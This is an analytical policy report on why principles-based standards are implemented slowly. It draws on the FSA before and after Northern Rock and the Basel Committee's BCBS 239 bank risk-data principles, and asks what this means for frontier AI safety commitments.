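# Why principles-based safety standards are slow to be implemented, and what this predicts for frontier AI commitments

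## Principles, rules and the stages of implementation

Under principles-based regulation, an authority states the result it wants and leaves firms to work out how to reach it. Authorities have used or considered this approach in banking, accounting, corporate governance and the decommissioning of nuclear power stations. Such principles tend to win agreement easily but take effect slowly. In 2013 the Basel Committee, the body of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international banking standards, published principles on how banks should collect and report data about their risks. The authorities on the Committee endorsed them, and the world's largest banks had three years to comply. In the Committee's last full count, published in 2023, two of 31 banks complied fully.

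The standard, known as BCBS 239, applied first to global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world financial system. Basel standards have no legal force of their own, so a country has to write them into its law or regulations, or its supervisor has to apply them in its own work. A supervisor is a public authority that continuously examines individual firms and can order them to change, unlike a court, which hears a case after the damage. Delay can therefore occur both when a country adopts a standard and when its banks carry it out. The legal scholar Julia Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, noted the common criticism that international finance had too many norms and, at least until then, no systematic way of getting them implemented.

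Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have publicly promised to test their models for severe risks and to keep those risks within limits. Most of these promises state an aim and leave the method to the company, and at first no law required companies to make or keep them. Whether these promises will be implemented as slowly as the bank data principles depends on why the banks were slow. The most obvious possible cause is the wording of the principles.

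### Two ways to write a requirement

A principle is a requirement that states an aim and leaves the means, and often the threshold for compliance, to judgment. A rule specifies in advance what a firm must do, so an inspector can check compliance with little judgment.

A requirement to prevent AI models from helping someone build a biological weapon could be written as a principle or as a rule. The principle might read, "Before release, a developer must take adequate steps to stop its model from giving serious help to weapon-makers." The rule might read, "At least 14 days before release, a developer must run test T, and it may not release a model that answers more than 20 per cent of the questions correctly." Two inspectors with the same test report would agree on whether the developer had followed the rule, but they could argue for months about whether its steps were adequate. However, a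 developer could follow the rule by training the model to do badly on test T while leaving the dangerous knowledge in place, and the rule would not cover a route to a weapon that the test's designers never thought of.

Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, drew a similar contrast using share dealing, and divided rules into simple and detailed ones. A simple, "bright line" rule sets a single measurable criterion, such as requiring a firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. It is easy to apply, but a firm can easily dodge it by bundling small orders until they pass the threshold. A detailed rule adds definitions, conditions and exceptions. It can fit the purpose better, but it always leaves gaps that a firm can look for. The corresponding principle requires the firm to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat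 them fairly. The principle is hard to dodge, but the firm knows what it must do only if it and the regulator mean the same thing by "fairly".

Black argued that precise words bring less certainty than lawyers often assume. Precision helps up to a point, but long and precise rules start to contradict one another and leave cases uncovered. In her account, certainty comes from a shared understanding among the regulator, the firm and whichever tribunal makes the final decision. She therefore favoured tiers, with principles on top and detailed rules beneath them where those rules help.

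### Who works out the details, and when

The economic analysis of this choice goes back to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), which uses "standard" for what this report calls a principle. Kaplow distinguishes the two by when the content of the law is decided. With a rule, the authority decides what the law requires before anyone acts. With a principle, each firm has to form its own view when it acts, and a supervisor or court settles the matter afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write than a principle, but less work each time somebody has to apply it.

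Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, while a principle costs 20 to write and 5 per use. The principle is cheaper at first, with a total cost of 70 after 10 uses against 110 for the rule. Both totals reach 120 at 20 uses. Beyond that the rule is cheaper, and by 100 uses it has cost 200 against 520 for the principle. In general, the break-even number of uses is the extra cost of writing the rule divided by its saving per use, here 80 / 4 = 20.

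These figures are invented, but they show how the choice depends on how often a requirement is used and how often the rule must be rewritten. If 31 banks each have to interpret a requirement once, they are past the break-even point, and the rule costs less than the principle (131 against 175). Five AI developers that each interpret a requirement once are well short of it, and the principle costs less (45 against 105). If each of the five then applies the requirement to five models, the rule becomes cheaper, at 125 against 145. Changes in technology favour the principle. An authority that has to rewrite its rule from scratch after every 15 uses will never recover the cost of writing it. By the fifteenth use the rule has cost 115 and the principle 95, and the gap widens with each rewrite.

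Kaplow also treated how detailed a law is as separate from when its content is decided. A rule can be simple or detailed, and so can the test that a court develops when it applies a principle after the event. Someone who objects that rules are too blunt for AI may be objecting only to simple rules.

Implementation depends most on who has to work out what a standard means each time it is applied. Under a principle, much of that work falls on the firm, which has to interpret the words for its own business before it can act on them. People are more likely to follow the law when they can learn what it requires in advance without much effort or expense, so a firm facing a vague requirement may act without having worked out what it means. It may also put the work off, because a deadline for meeting a principle doesn't set a date by which the firm must decide what meeting it involves. The firm also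 knows its own costs better than the authority does, which gives it an incentive to claim that measures are too expensive where "adequate" depends partly on what is affordable.

### What principles need in order to work

The cost analysis assumes that somebody applies the texts it compares. Black examined what it takes to apply a principle, and first distinguished the rulebook from the practice. Regulation can be principles-based in form, meaning that the rulebook opens with broad statements, or in substance, meaning that the regulator interprets requirements by their purpose, looks at outcomes and negotiates before it punishes. A regime that has both is "full" principles-based regulation, and it is also "polycentric" if trade associations, consultants and other outsiders help to settle what the principles mean.

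Principles-based rules and principles-based supervision can exist without each other. In British Columbia, the legislature passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 that never came into force, but the provincial securities commission changed how it supervised anyway. In accounting, by contrast, the American and British provisions relevant to the collapse of the energy company Enron were almost identical, but the two countries applied them differently, according to research by David Kershaw that Black cited.

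Principles-based regulation depends on the regulator and the firm discussing what a principle means in a given case. The firm is responsible for thinking it through and the regulator for giving clear guidance, and each tends to think the other should do more. The firm also carries what Black called interpretive risk, the chance that it reads the principle in good faith and the regulator later disagrees. If every such mistake brings a penalty, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves and the principles will fall out of use, but if no breach ever does, nobody will take the principles seriously. The conventional answer is to negotiate first, then apply increasingly severe sanctions to a firm that still does not comply.

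Principles let a regulator act against conduct that no specific rule forbids. In 2005, Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit over trades made in London. The bank's traders had used a program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. They broke no specific rule, because no rule-maker had imagined the manoeuvre, so the regulator relied on two general principles about care and the control of risk.

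Black set out seven paradoxes, or ways in which principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters promise. Three concern meaning. General words can acquire a precise meaning that the text doesn't state. For example, the rules of London's junior stock market set no minimum share of a company that had to be on public sale, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10 per cent. Plain language should help communication, but the Financial Services Authority elaborated on its principles in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff searched each one for hints. Freedom to choose a method can also make firms more cautious and more alike, as nervous firms buy similar systems from the same few consultants.

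The enforcement paradox, already described, is that principles lose credibility if regulators punish too little and turn into detailed rules if they punish too much. Two more paradoxes arise inside the firm. Principles give compliance departments a larger role, but this can overload a department that was already weak. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC that Black cited, 30 per cent of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant hurdle. Principles are also meant to encourage ethical judgment, but a firm that has to estimate the risk of being wrong may start to treat non-compliance as one more risk to weigh, and to discuss whether it will get caught.

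The last paradox is that principles can build trust between a regulator and firms, but work only if some trust already exists. Without it, firms will not share their doubts about what they are doing, and the regulator will not let them choose how to meet the principles.

Much of Black's argument rests on examples, mostly British and financial, and it doesn't measure how often each paradox occurs. Black also made clear that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems. Compliance departments can be weak and regulators timid under rules as well as principles. But principles make the work of both harder, because someone has to exercise judgment wherever a rule would have supplied the answer.

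### The Financial Services Authority before and after Northern Rock

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance until 2013, tried this approach on a large scale. Its rulebook was based on eleven Principles for Businesses, supplemented by several thousand pages of more detailed provisions. In April 2007 the FSA announced a "more principles-based" approach. It argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms from selling unsuitable products, and that principles would last longer in a changing market, make sense to senior managers and draw attention to the purpose of a requirement. The approach also had a commercial side, because London was competing with New York for financial business and politicians advertised British regulation as "light touch".

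That September, depositors queued to take their money out of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from wholesale money markets. It was the first run on the retail deposits of a British bank since Victorian times. In January 2008 the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* held the directors principally responsible for pursuing a reckless business model. It also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty" to keep the bank from posing a risk to the system.

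Northern Rock was nominally under "close and continuous" supervision by the FSA. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports what the FSA's own auditors found. Between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, supervisors held eight "close and continuous" meetings with the bank, none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 such meetings in 2007 up to the same date. Northern Rock was also the only "high impact" firm without a risk mitigation programme, and until June 2006 a department that dealt mainly with insurance companies supervised it.

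The FSA's board concluded that its philosophy was sound but its execution had been at fault. Its press release of March 2008, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision*, reaffirmed "more principles-based regulation" and promised more staff and closer oversight of supervisors. The board added that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have saved the bank. This claim suited the FSA, but it is hard to refute, since the bank's troubles became acute when its funding markets froze. *Sants stands by FSA principles-based approach* reports that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, took the same position in a speech to retail firms.

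Sants's tone had changed a year later, with the wider banking crisis under way. In March 2009 he said that a principles-based approach "does not work with participants who have no principles", in Compliance Week's version. The law firm Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change Intensive Supervision* (2009) quoted him as calling it "illusory" to think that the FSA could operate on principles alone, partly because European law contained many rules and partly because some areas, such as the soundness of banks, needed them. But *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants* reported that he also denied having given up principles-based ideas.

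The FSA's actions support the denial. Black found that the eleven Principles stayed in force and that the character of the rulebook did not change. The FSA did change how it supervised the largest firms. It increased its supervisory staff by 30 per cent and required a member of its risk division to attend key supervisory meetings. It had previously treated approval of candidates for influential posts at firms as largely administrative, but between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates and rejected 25. Fines rose by 53 per cent in 2009–10.

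An even better comparison comes from before the crisis, when the FSA left Northern Rock almost unwatched but ran an intrusive programme called Treating Customers Fairly, which rested on one sentence of the same rulebook. Firms had to collect management information to show that they were achieving the programme's six outcomes, send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff, and demonstrate fair treatment at every step from product design to complaints handling. Black attributed the difference largely to politics. Retail customers vote, and firms had a long history of selling them bad products, whereas wholesale banking could move to another country. On this reading, the FSA's problem was arguably that its supervision of big banks had not been principles-based enough.

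Both sets of firms had the same regulator and the same rulebook in the same years, so the wording cannot explain why only one set got close attention. The comparison doesn't show whether that attention did any good, and in 2008 Black considered it too early to tell whether the programme had reduced mis-selling. The use of principles may also still have mattered. A fixed limit on short-term wholesale funding might have checked Northern Rock's growth even with an inattentive supervisor, because a breach would have shown up in the figures. Principles depend more on supervisors' attention than such a limit does, and attention is the easiest part of supervision for political pressure to take away.

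### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for beginning with principles in frontier AI. It places requirements on a spectrum from principles to rules, with "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" near one end and an obligation to test models under a named protocol near the other. The right place on the spectrum can vary by requirement and change over time. For each safety practice, the paper considers the most specific its requirement should be, and then who should specify it. It applies this method to nine practices, including testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft.

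They recommend that policymakers start by making high-level principles mandatory, with rules only for the requirements that are ready for them. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up the capacity to regulate. Over time the regime should probably become more rule-based. The advice has seven stated conditions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
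- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Anyone who rejects these assumptions, Schuett and colleagues accept, may have reason to prefer more rules from the start.

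The first two conditions restate the problem of the rule that needs constant rewriting, and they also explain why the advice is temporary. The case for writing practices down as rules gets stronger as the practices settle and developers apply them to model after model. But somebody has to notice when the case is strong enough and act on it, quite possibly against the wishes of companies that are used to choosing their own practices.

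The condition about incentives is harder to reconcile with Black's view that principles could not work without mutual trust. Schuett and colleagues expect developers' interests to diverge from the public's, and rely on close oversight where Black relied on trust. Their approach therefore depends heavily on overseers who, according to the fifth condition, know too little. If principles come into force before governments have built the capacity to judge compliance, developers will for a time have obligations that no outsider can assess. The FSA had legal powers, specialist staff and a right of access, and it still failed to keep track of Northern Rock. Judging a company's practices may well be easier than writing rules for them, as the sixth condition holds, but only if the regulator examines those practices.

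The political pressure that Black described is also likely to recur. Governments compete to host frontier AI developers, which makes these companies more like London's wholesale banks than its high-street lenders. That pressure weakens the plan for close oversight. Relying on rules instead would not avoid the problem, because the same pressure can produce weak rules, and a weak rule in a fast-moving field may be obsolete before anyone enforces it.

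### Four stages from text to practice

Implementation is the process of turning a written standard into working practice. Arguments about whether a firm has "implemented" something are often confused because one side means that the board has approved a policy and the other means that the policy works. Dividing implementation into four stages separates these meanings, and each stage requires its own kind of evidence. The right-hand column applies the stages to the earlier weapons principle, which requires a developer to take adequate steps before releasing a model.

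| Stage | Evidence that would show it | For the weapons principle |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in name | A signature, a public promise, a board resolution or, for an international standard, a national text that takes it up | The developer announces that it will take adequate steps |
| Specified inside the organisation | Internal documents that turn the aim into tasks, with a responsible person, a budget, a date and a pass mark | A procedure names the tests, the score that blocks a release and the manager who decides |
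| Running in practice | Records that the work itself leaves behind, over more than one cycle and under pressure | Dated test results for successive models, including any release that the developer delayed or changed because of them |
| Confirmed by an outsider | A finding by someone whom the firm does not control, with access to the records and freedom to report a failure | An independent examiner repeats some of the tests and checks what the developer did about the results |

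Specification is usually the hard step in implementing a principle. With a rule, much of that work is already done, because the authority has chosen the test and the pass mark. A firm that adopts a principle has done none of it, although its public statement may look much the same. A reader can check whether the firm has specified the principle by looking in its internal documents for what would count as failure. If nothing would, the firm has only restated the principle in its own words.

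Evidence of running practice is harder to get, because firms publish policies more readily than logs. The Northern Rock audit provided such evidence by counting meetings, which showed that the bank had not received the close and continuous supervision the FSA had specified. From that specification and the FSA's framework for supervising by risk, a reader would have placed the FSA at the second stage and might have assumed the third. The count came only after the run, from an audit division that was independent of the supervisors but still part of the FSA. Black compared the FSA with the banks themselves, whose risk controls had also looked better on paper than in use.

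Outside confirmation varies in strength. A supervisor who can demand records, question staff and return the following year learns more than a consultant who reads documents management has selected, and whose fee may influence the findings. A firm's assessment of itself can be honest and useful, but it does not reach the fourth stage, however detailed it is. A clean report holds only for the period it covers, since reorganisations, staff cuts and new products can undo a practice that worked. The lack of a report does not show that a firm's practice is poor, since a small team may do careful work for years before anyone outside examines it.

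## BCBS 239: thirteen years of principles for bank risk data

Few sets of principles have as long a record of implementation as BCBS 239. Between 2013 and 2023, the Basel Committee published seven progress reports on its adoption by about 30 of the world's largest banks. The reports cover the same eleven requirements for almost a decade, from the banks' first plans to what supervisors found when they inspected the results.

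### The question banks could not answer in 2008

The standard grew out of a failure in the financial crisis that began in 2007. When a large firm looked likely to collapse, the banks that had lent to it or traded with it needed to know how much they would lose in total if it failed. Many could not work this out quickly. The Basel Committee explained in *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) that these banks' systems could not add up exposures accurately across business lines and subsidiaries, and that some banks could not manage their risks properly as a result.

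An example shows why the question is hard. Suppose a bank's London office has lent 400 million to a securities firm called Alder. Alder also owes the bank's New York derivatives desk 150 million, and the desk holds 100 million of collateral against that debt. A subsidiary in Singapore owns 60 million of Alder's bonds, and the Frankfurt office has promised Alder a credit line of 200 million that it has not yet used. If Alder fails and its creditors recover nothing, the bank loses 400 + (150 − 100) + 60 = 510 million. If Alder draws the full credit line earlier the same day, the loss is 710 million.

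Adding up the five figures takes a minute, but collecting them by telephone and spreadsheet may take staff days, and they may miss something. London may list the client as Alder plc, New York as Alder Holdings, and Singapore under a number. The loan figure may date from the end of the month and the derivatives figure from the previous evening. Somebody also has to know that the Frankfurt credit line exists.

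The Committee calls this work risk data aggregation. It issued the principles in January 2013 in response to a call from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, for a set of supervisory expectations with a deadline. Banks that the Board had designated as G-SIBs by November 2012 had until January 2016 to comply, and banks designated later had three years from their designation. The Committee warned that the work might slow down as memories of the crisis faded, because data systems need heavy investment and may bring benefits only in the long term.

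### What the principles ask of a bank

BCBS 239 contains fourteen principles, of which eleven apply to banks and three to supervisors.

| Principle | What a bank should have |
|---|---|
| 1. Governance | A board and senior managers who approve the arrangements for risk data, provide the resources and know the limitations |
| 2. Data architecture and IT infrastructure | Systems that support risk reporting in normal times and in a crisis, with consistent naming across the group |
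| 3. Accuracy and integrity | Reliable data, put together largely by automated means |
| 4. Completeness | All material risk data from the whole group, in a form that staff can sort by business, legal entity, region and so on |
| 5. Timeliness | Up-to-date totals "in a timely manner" |
| 6. Adaptability | The ability to answer one-off requests, including in a crisis |
| 7. Accuracy of reports | Reports that reflect risk exactly and that staff have checked |
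| 8. Comprehensiveness | Reports that cover all material risks |
| 9. Clarity and usefulness | Reports that their readers can understand and act on |
| 10. Frequency | Reports as often as the readers and the risk require, and more often in a crisis |
| 11. Distribution | Reports that reach the right people and stay confidential |

The Committee treats Principles 1 and 2 as preconditions for the others. To answer the question about Alder, a bank needs a common name for the client (Principle 2), figures from every unit (Principle 4) that are recent enough to use (Principle 5), and the ability to combine them in a way nobody had asked for before (Principle 6).

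None of these requirements has a pass mark. Under the principle on timeliness, for example, how fast a bank must produce its data depends on how volatile and important the risk is, and on how often the bank needs the report. Principle 10 leaves that frequency to the board, senior managers and other recipients, and the glossary defines timeliness as having data soon enough to produce reports at the established frequency. In effect, a bank is timely if it keeps to a timetable it set for itself, provided its supervisor finds the timetable suitable.

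Suppose three banks receive the Alder question at noon. Bank A answers by two o'clock, Bank B the next morning and Bank C after three days. In a crisis the Committee expects critical reports "within a very short period of time", and adds that banks may need some figures the same day. Bank C has almost certainly failed, but Bank B could satisfy one supervisor and not another. A rule could have settled this by requiring a bank, for example, to report its total exposure to any of its 100 largest counterparties within four hours, with an error of no more than 2 per cent.

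The Basel Committee explicitly decided against setting objective or quantitative benchmarks because it considered banks too different in their business models, structures and risks (*Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation*, 2018).

That decision left banks and supervisors much to argue about. For example, a bank may leave information out of its risk data only if the omission would not affect a decision. According to the 2016 assessment, banks were struggling to define thresholds for this that their supervisors would accept, while the supervisors declined to prescribe any. Some banks based their thresholds on a share of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are), and others on the reports their managers had identified as critical. After the first progress report came out in December 2013, banks had already complained that the principles were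 not specific enough, as Davidson reported in *Banks falling behind on Basel risk data principles*. They also asked supervisors to be more flexible, which is hard to reconcile with asking for more specific principles.

### Forecasts and results

The progress reports rate each bank on each principle from 1 to 4:

- 4 means that the bank fully complies and achieves the objective with its existing systems and processes.
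- 3 means that it largely complies and needs to take only minor actions.
- 2 means that it is materially non-compliant and needs to take significant actions.
- 1 means that it has not implemented the principle.

Applying the scale also requires judgment, because it does not define the boundary between "minor" and "significant". The headline count is very strict, because a bank counts as fully compliant only if it scores 4 on all eleven principles. If a bank had an independent 80 per cent chance of a 4 on each principle, it would score eleven 4s only 8.6 per cent of the time (0.8¹¹). Among 31 such banks, two or three would pass on average. Real scores are not independent, because poor IT lowers several of them at once. The banks were also not all close to full compliance, since the average rating in the 2017 assessment was below 3 on eight of the eleven principles.

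At first many banks expected to be ready on time. In the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2013), 10 of 30 banks predicted they would miss the January 2016 deadline, mainly because of large IT projects that would take years. In the next survey, the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2015), the number had risen to 14, while the other 16 still planned to comply.

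The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2017) found that only one bank had fully complied with the principles by the deadline. The Committee described the level of compliance as unsatisfactory. This was the first report in the series in which supervisors gave the ratings.

Supervisors' forecasts were no better. In the 2016 assessment they expected 11 banks to comply fully by the end of 2017, and three did. They expected 26 of 30 to comply by the end of 2018, according to a Moody's summary in Digital Finance Analytics' *Basel Committee’s Adverse Assessment of G-SIBs Risk-Reporting Practices Is Credit Negative*. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) found that none had. It also set out new dates, under which 29 of 34 banks would comply fully by the end of 2021. The Committee's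 *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) showed that two of 31 had done so six months after that date.

| Report | Position assessed | Who gave the ratings | Banks assessed | Fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 2013 | Banks | 30 | 0 |
| January 2015 | 2014 | Banks | 30 | 0 |
| March 2017 | 2016 | Supervisors | 30 | 1 |
| June 2018 | End of 2017 | Supervisors | 30 | 3 |
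| April 2020 | End of 2018 | Supervisors | 34 | 0 |
| November 2023 | June 2022 | Supervisors | 31 | 2 |

The figures for 2013 and 2014 are zero because no bank gave itself a 4 on Principle 2. The table omits the last round of self-assessments, which the Basel Committee published in its third progress report in December 2015, about two weeks before the deadline.

The group of banks also changed between the 2020 and 2023 reports, whose attached lists show four Chinese banks leaving and Canada's Toronto-Dominion joining. Because the Committee does not publish individual banks' ratings, an outsider cannot tell whether the two banks rated compliant in 2022 were among the three rated compliant in 2017.

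### How a rating can fall

Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, the number of fully compliant banks fell from three to none, even though the average rating rose on every principle.

The Basel Committee attributed the downgrades partly to better analysis inside the banks and partly to the wider scope of their projects. A bank might have earned a 4 for its main credit and market risk reports, then lost it once the assessment covered more subsidiaries or other types of report. Some banks had downgraded themselves for a similar reason in 2014, when they realised that the principles covered more risks and legal entities than they had thought.

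Supervisors at first relied heavily on documents and on what banks told them, but later made more use of on-site inspections and "fire drills", in which a bank must produce particular figures by a short deadline. Some supervisors told the Basel Committee that what they saw on site could differ surprisingly from what the same bank had told them remotely. These more intrusive methods may also explain some of the changes in ratings between 2019 and 2022.

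Real crises then tested the banks' systems more severely than any drill. Supervisors asked for detailed figures at short notice during the pandemic, after the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021, and again after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Some banks had to return to manual methods that they could not have kept up for long. More than a decade after the financial crisis that prompted the standard, one of the world's largest banks, described in the Basel Committee's case studies, had mostly recorded its risks as group totals, and realised only under stress that it needed ready information on its exposure to individual counterparties.

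The 2022 ratings were generally higher than those in 2017, but not clearly higher than those in 2019. More banks scored 4 on governance and on IT infrastructure, but the average governance score slipped because more banks also scored 2 and one fell to 1. Average scores for timeliness and report accuracy also fell, while those for completeness, adaptability and clarity barely changed.

A lower rating may mean that a bank's data got worse, perhaps after a merger, or that its supervisor found an old weakness. The published figures do not separate the two. If closer inspection explains much of the decline, the early ratings were too generous, and the three banks that passed in 2017 might not have passed the 2022 examination.

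### Delays from the work and delays from the wording

The Basel Committee identifies old and fragmented IT as the main obstacle. Large banks have grown by merger and by adding systems for each new business, so the same client or loan may appear in several databases under different definitions. Several banks still had no common classification of their data and no complete record of where each figure came from and how it changed before reaching a report (data lineage). Without that record, staff who find an error in a total cannot easily trace it to its source.

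Repairs take years because the projects depend on one another. A bank cannot finish a central risk database until the systems that feed it work properly, and those systems may depend on other unfinished projects. Some foreign subsidiaries have to keep separate systems to satisfy local regulators, and laws in some countries restrict what data they may send to head office. One bank set out to reduce the number of its data lakes (central stores of raw data) after finding that some of the data was duplicated or unused, but local regulation, tight budgets and a shortage of specialists slowed the work.

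These delays come from the work itself, so banks would have faced the same obstacles under a precise rule. A bank could even have met a four-hour limit without repairing its systems, by keeping a large team ready to compile the figures by hand. Banks already relied heavily on manual workarounds under the principles.

A lack of money and attention also slowed implementation. In 2014, most banks called their IT projects a high priority, and the banks that commented on funding said the projects were fully funded. The Basel Committee later concluded that programmes had often been underfunded, too narrow and short of attention from boards and senior managers. At certain banks, leaders were not aware enough of the data problems to provide a budget or hold anyone responsible. Several banks had also failed to understand how complex and interdependent their projects were.

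Managers' funding choices contributed to this neglect, which neither the difficulty of the work nor the standard's wording fully explains. Managers could have underfunded work on a detailed rule too, but the wording may have made neglect easier. The standard set one final date and left the earlier steps to each bank and its supervisor, so a bank whose board approved a plan in 2013 had no public milestone to meet until 2016.

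The scope of the programmes grew for several reasons. Banks changed their businesses, and supervisors wanted more detailed data more often. Many banks also chose to include financial and regulatory reporting in the same programme, which is sensible if all these reports draw on the same databases, but this delayed completion. The wording of the principles contributed because it made banks mainly responsible for deciding what their programmes should cover. Some supervisors interpreted the principles more broadly than the banks had and later told them to extend their coverage, so part of the work started late.

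The Basel Committee listed rising expectations, along with banks' underestimation of the effort, among the reasons expected compliance dates had moved back. A supervisor who learns more about data systems can ask for more under the word "timely" without changing the text, so a bank could do what it had planned and still fall short.

The 2023 report does not list vague wording among the causes of delay, but the Committee wrote the principles and may not be the best judge of them. The banks that complained, for their part, had an interest in blaming the text. The 2014 survey is better evidence. In it, banks rated themselves on 21 specific requirements as well as on the eleven principles. The lowest average, 2.17, was for data taxonomies, the common classification and naming of data. This is one of the more concrete requirements in the standard, yet 24 of 30 banks gave themselves a 1 or a 2.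 The highest average, 3.37, was for the much vaguer requirement that reporting be in line with the bank's business model and risk profile, on which no bank rated itself below 3.

Consistent naming may be harder than sensible reporting. A vague requirement also makes it easy for a bank to rate itself generously. In either case, banks knew what to do about naming and still did not get it done. The wording therefore probably explains the disagreement over when a bank has finished more than it explains the delay in building systems.

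### Banks that consider themselves finished

That disagreement was still visible in 2022. Banks tended to view their progress more favourably than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant, and a few of these had done so for several assessments, yet they were still struggling with data problems across the organisation and running multi-year programmes to fix them. The Basel Committee does not say how many banks were in this position.

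The banks may hold this position honestly. Most of them regarded the principles as narrower than the data problems they were trying to fix. A bank can reasonably think that BCBS 239 covers a set of key risk reports, bring those reports up to standard and treat errors elsewhere as a separate matter. A supervisor who thinks the principles cover every material source of those reports will give the same bank a 2. Both the bank and the supervisor can defend their readings because the text leaves the boundary to judgment.

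The early surveys contain clearer signs of optimism. In 2014, 15 banks rated themselves materially non-compliant on accuracy and integrity, but 10 of them expected to comply by January 2016. Seven banks gave themselves a 4 for covering all material risks in their reports but only a 3 for the completeness of the underlying data, and the Basel Committee doubted how reliable such reports could be. None of the nine or ten banks that expected to miss the deadline on IT infrastructure thought this would materially affect their risk decisions.

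The average ratings from banks and supervisors were surprisingly close, though. Across all eleven principles, banks rated themselves 2.85 on average in 2014, while supervisors' ratings averaged 2.89 in 2016 and 2.91 in 2017. Supervisors had also found the 2014 self-assessments generally credible, although they had not formally checked them. If banks improved their systems between 2014 and 2016, supervisors may have marked more strictly than the similar averages suggest. Even so, there is little sign that banks had inflated their scores across the board. Banks were much less reliable at predicting when they would finish implementing the principles, and some wrongly believed they had finished.

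### "Largely compliant" and still unfinished

The count of two banks out of 31 makes compliance look worse than the ratings as a whole do. The Basel Committee reported that by 2022 most banks were "largely" or "fully" compliant across the principles, and "largely" is defined as needing only minor further action. But the Committee also wrote that most banks still had significant work to do. Both statements can be true if a bank scores 3 ("largely compliant") on most principles and 2 on the one or two that involve rebuilding its systems.

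Banks had also made changes that the headline count does not include. By the end of 2017 every bank in the assessment had a roadmap that its supervisor had examined, so all of them had at least started to specify the work internally. Many went on to appoint people responsible for particular data, improve their data dictionaries and set up independent teams to check the results. One bank in the 2023 case studies upgraded its main system to collect individual transactions from its subsidiaries. The chief executive chaired monthly meetings on the project, the board monitored it, and supervisors checked its progress every six months. The bank can now combine those transactions at group level, so a large international bank can meet at least part of what the principles require.

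The Committee also regards adoption as a continuing process. When a bank buys a competitor or starts trading a new product, its data systems may no longer be adequate, even if the bank received a rating of 4 the previous year. This justifies repeated assessment, but it is a weaker excuse for missing the original deadline, because a bank can be fully compliant at one time and need further work later, as the 2017 and 2022 ratings imply.

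The language of the deadline softened. In 2013 the Basel Committee wrote that the designated banks "must meet these Principles by January 2016". Its 2023 report calls the same date the "expected date of compliance", and a footnote explains that some countries never made the principles part of their national framework, although all supported their adoption. In those countries, banks faced principles that were broadly worded and not formally required. Elsewhere, compliance depended largely on how firmly supervisors followed up, and they mostly relied on letters and reviews.

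The Basel Committee published *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) on 6 January 2026, three days before the principles' thirteenth anniversary. The newsletter is based on recent meetings with supervisors and banks and gives no ratings. The Committee states that the newsletter is for information only and sets no new guidance or expectations. It also states that meeting the intended outcomes "remains a continuous effort".

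Many of the difficulties described in the newsletter also appear in the earlier reports. Banks still struggle to trace data through old systems, and some cannot easily produce accurate one-off reports in a crisis. At some banks, resistance to change, divided responsibilities and too little attention from senior managers still delay the work. Artificial intelligence may help automate some of it, but banks are at an early stage of using it, and the results depend on the quality of the data they start with. The Committee suggests that banks consider extra checks on figures they know are weak and treat those figures with more caution. The newsletter includes no deadline for finishing the work and no count of the banks that have finished.

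## How supervisors followed up on bank risk data

The Basel Committee could count the banks that complied with BCBS 239 but had no power to order any bank to act. National supervisors had that power, as did the European Central Bank (ECB), which has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014. These supervisors had some strong measures available but used mild ones for most of the decade.

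### From letter to fine

Supervisors use the first four tools in the table to find faults and the rest to get them corrected. The right-hand column gives the situation in 2022, as supervisors described it for the Basel Committee's 2023 report.

| Tool | How it works | Use on risk data |
|---|---|---|
| Review of documents and self-assessments | The supervisor reads the bank's reports and the bank's own rating of itself | Typical, as routine work |
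| On-site inspection | Inspectors work inside the bank, question staff and trace figures to their source | In use, but the Committee wanted more |
| Test exercise ("fire drill") | The bank must produce particular figures by a short deadline | In some countries |
| Work with external auditors | Auditors help the supervisor to examine the bank | In a few countries |
| Follow-up letter | The supervisor sets out the faults it found and what it expects the bank to do | Common |
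| Mandated review | The bank must arrange an independent examination of its own systems | Common |
| Capital add-on | The bank must fund its business with more shareholders' money | Very rare |
| Limits on dividends or on business | The bank may not pay out profits, or may not expand in some area | Very rare |
| Fine | The bank pays a penalty | One of the harsher steps the Committee asked supervisors to consider |

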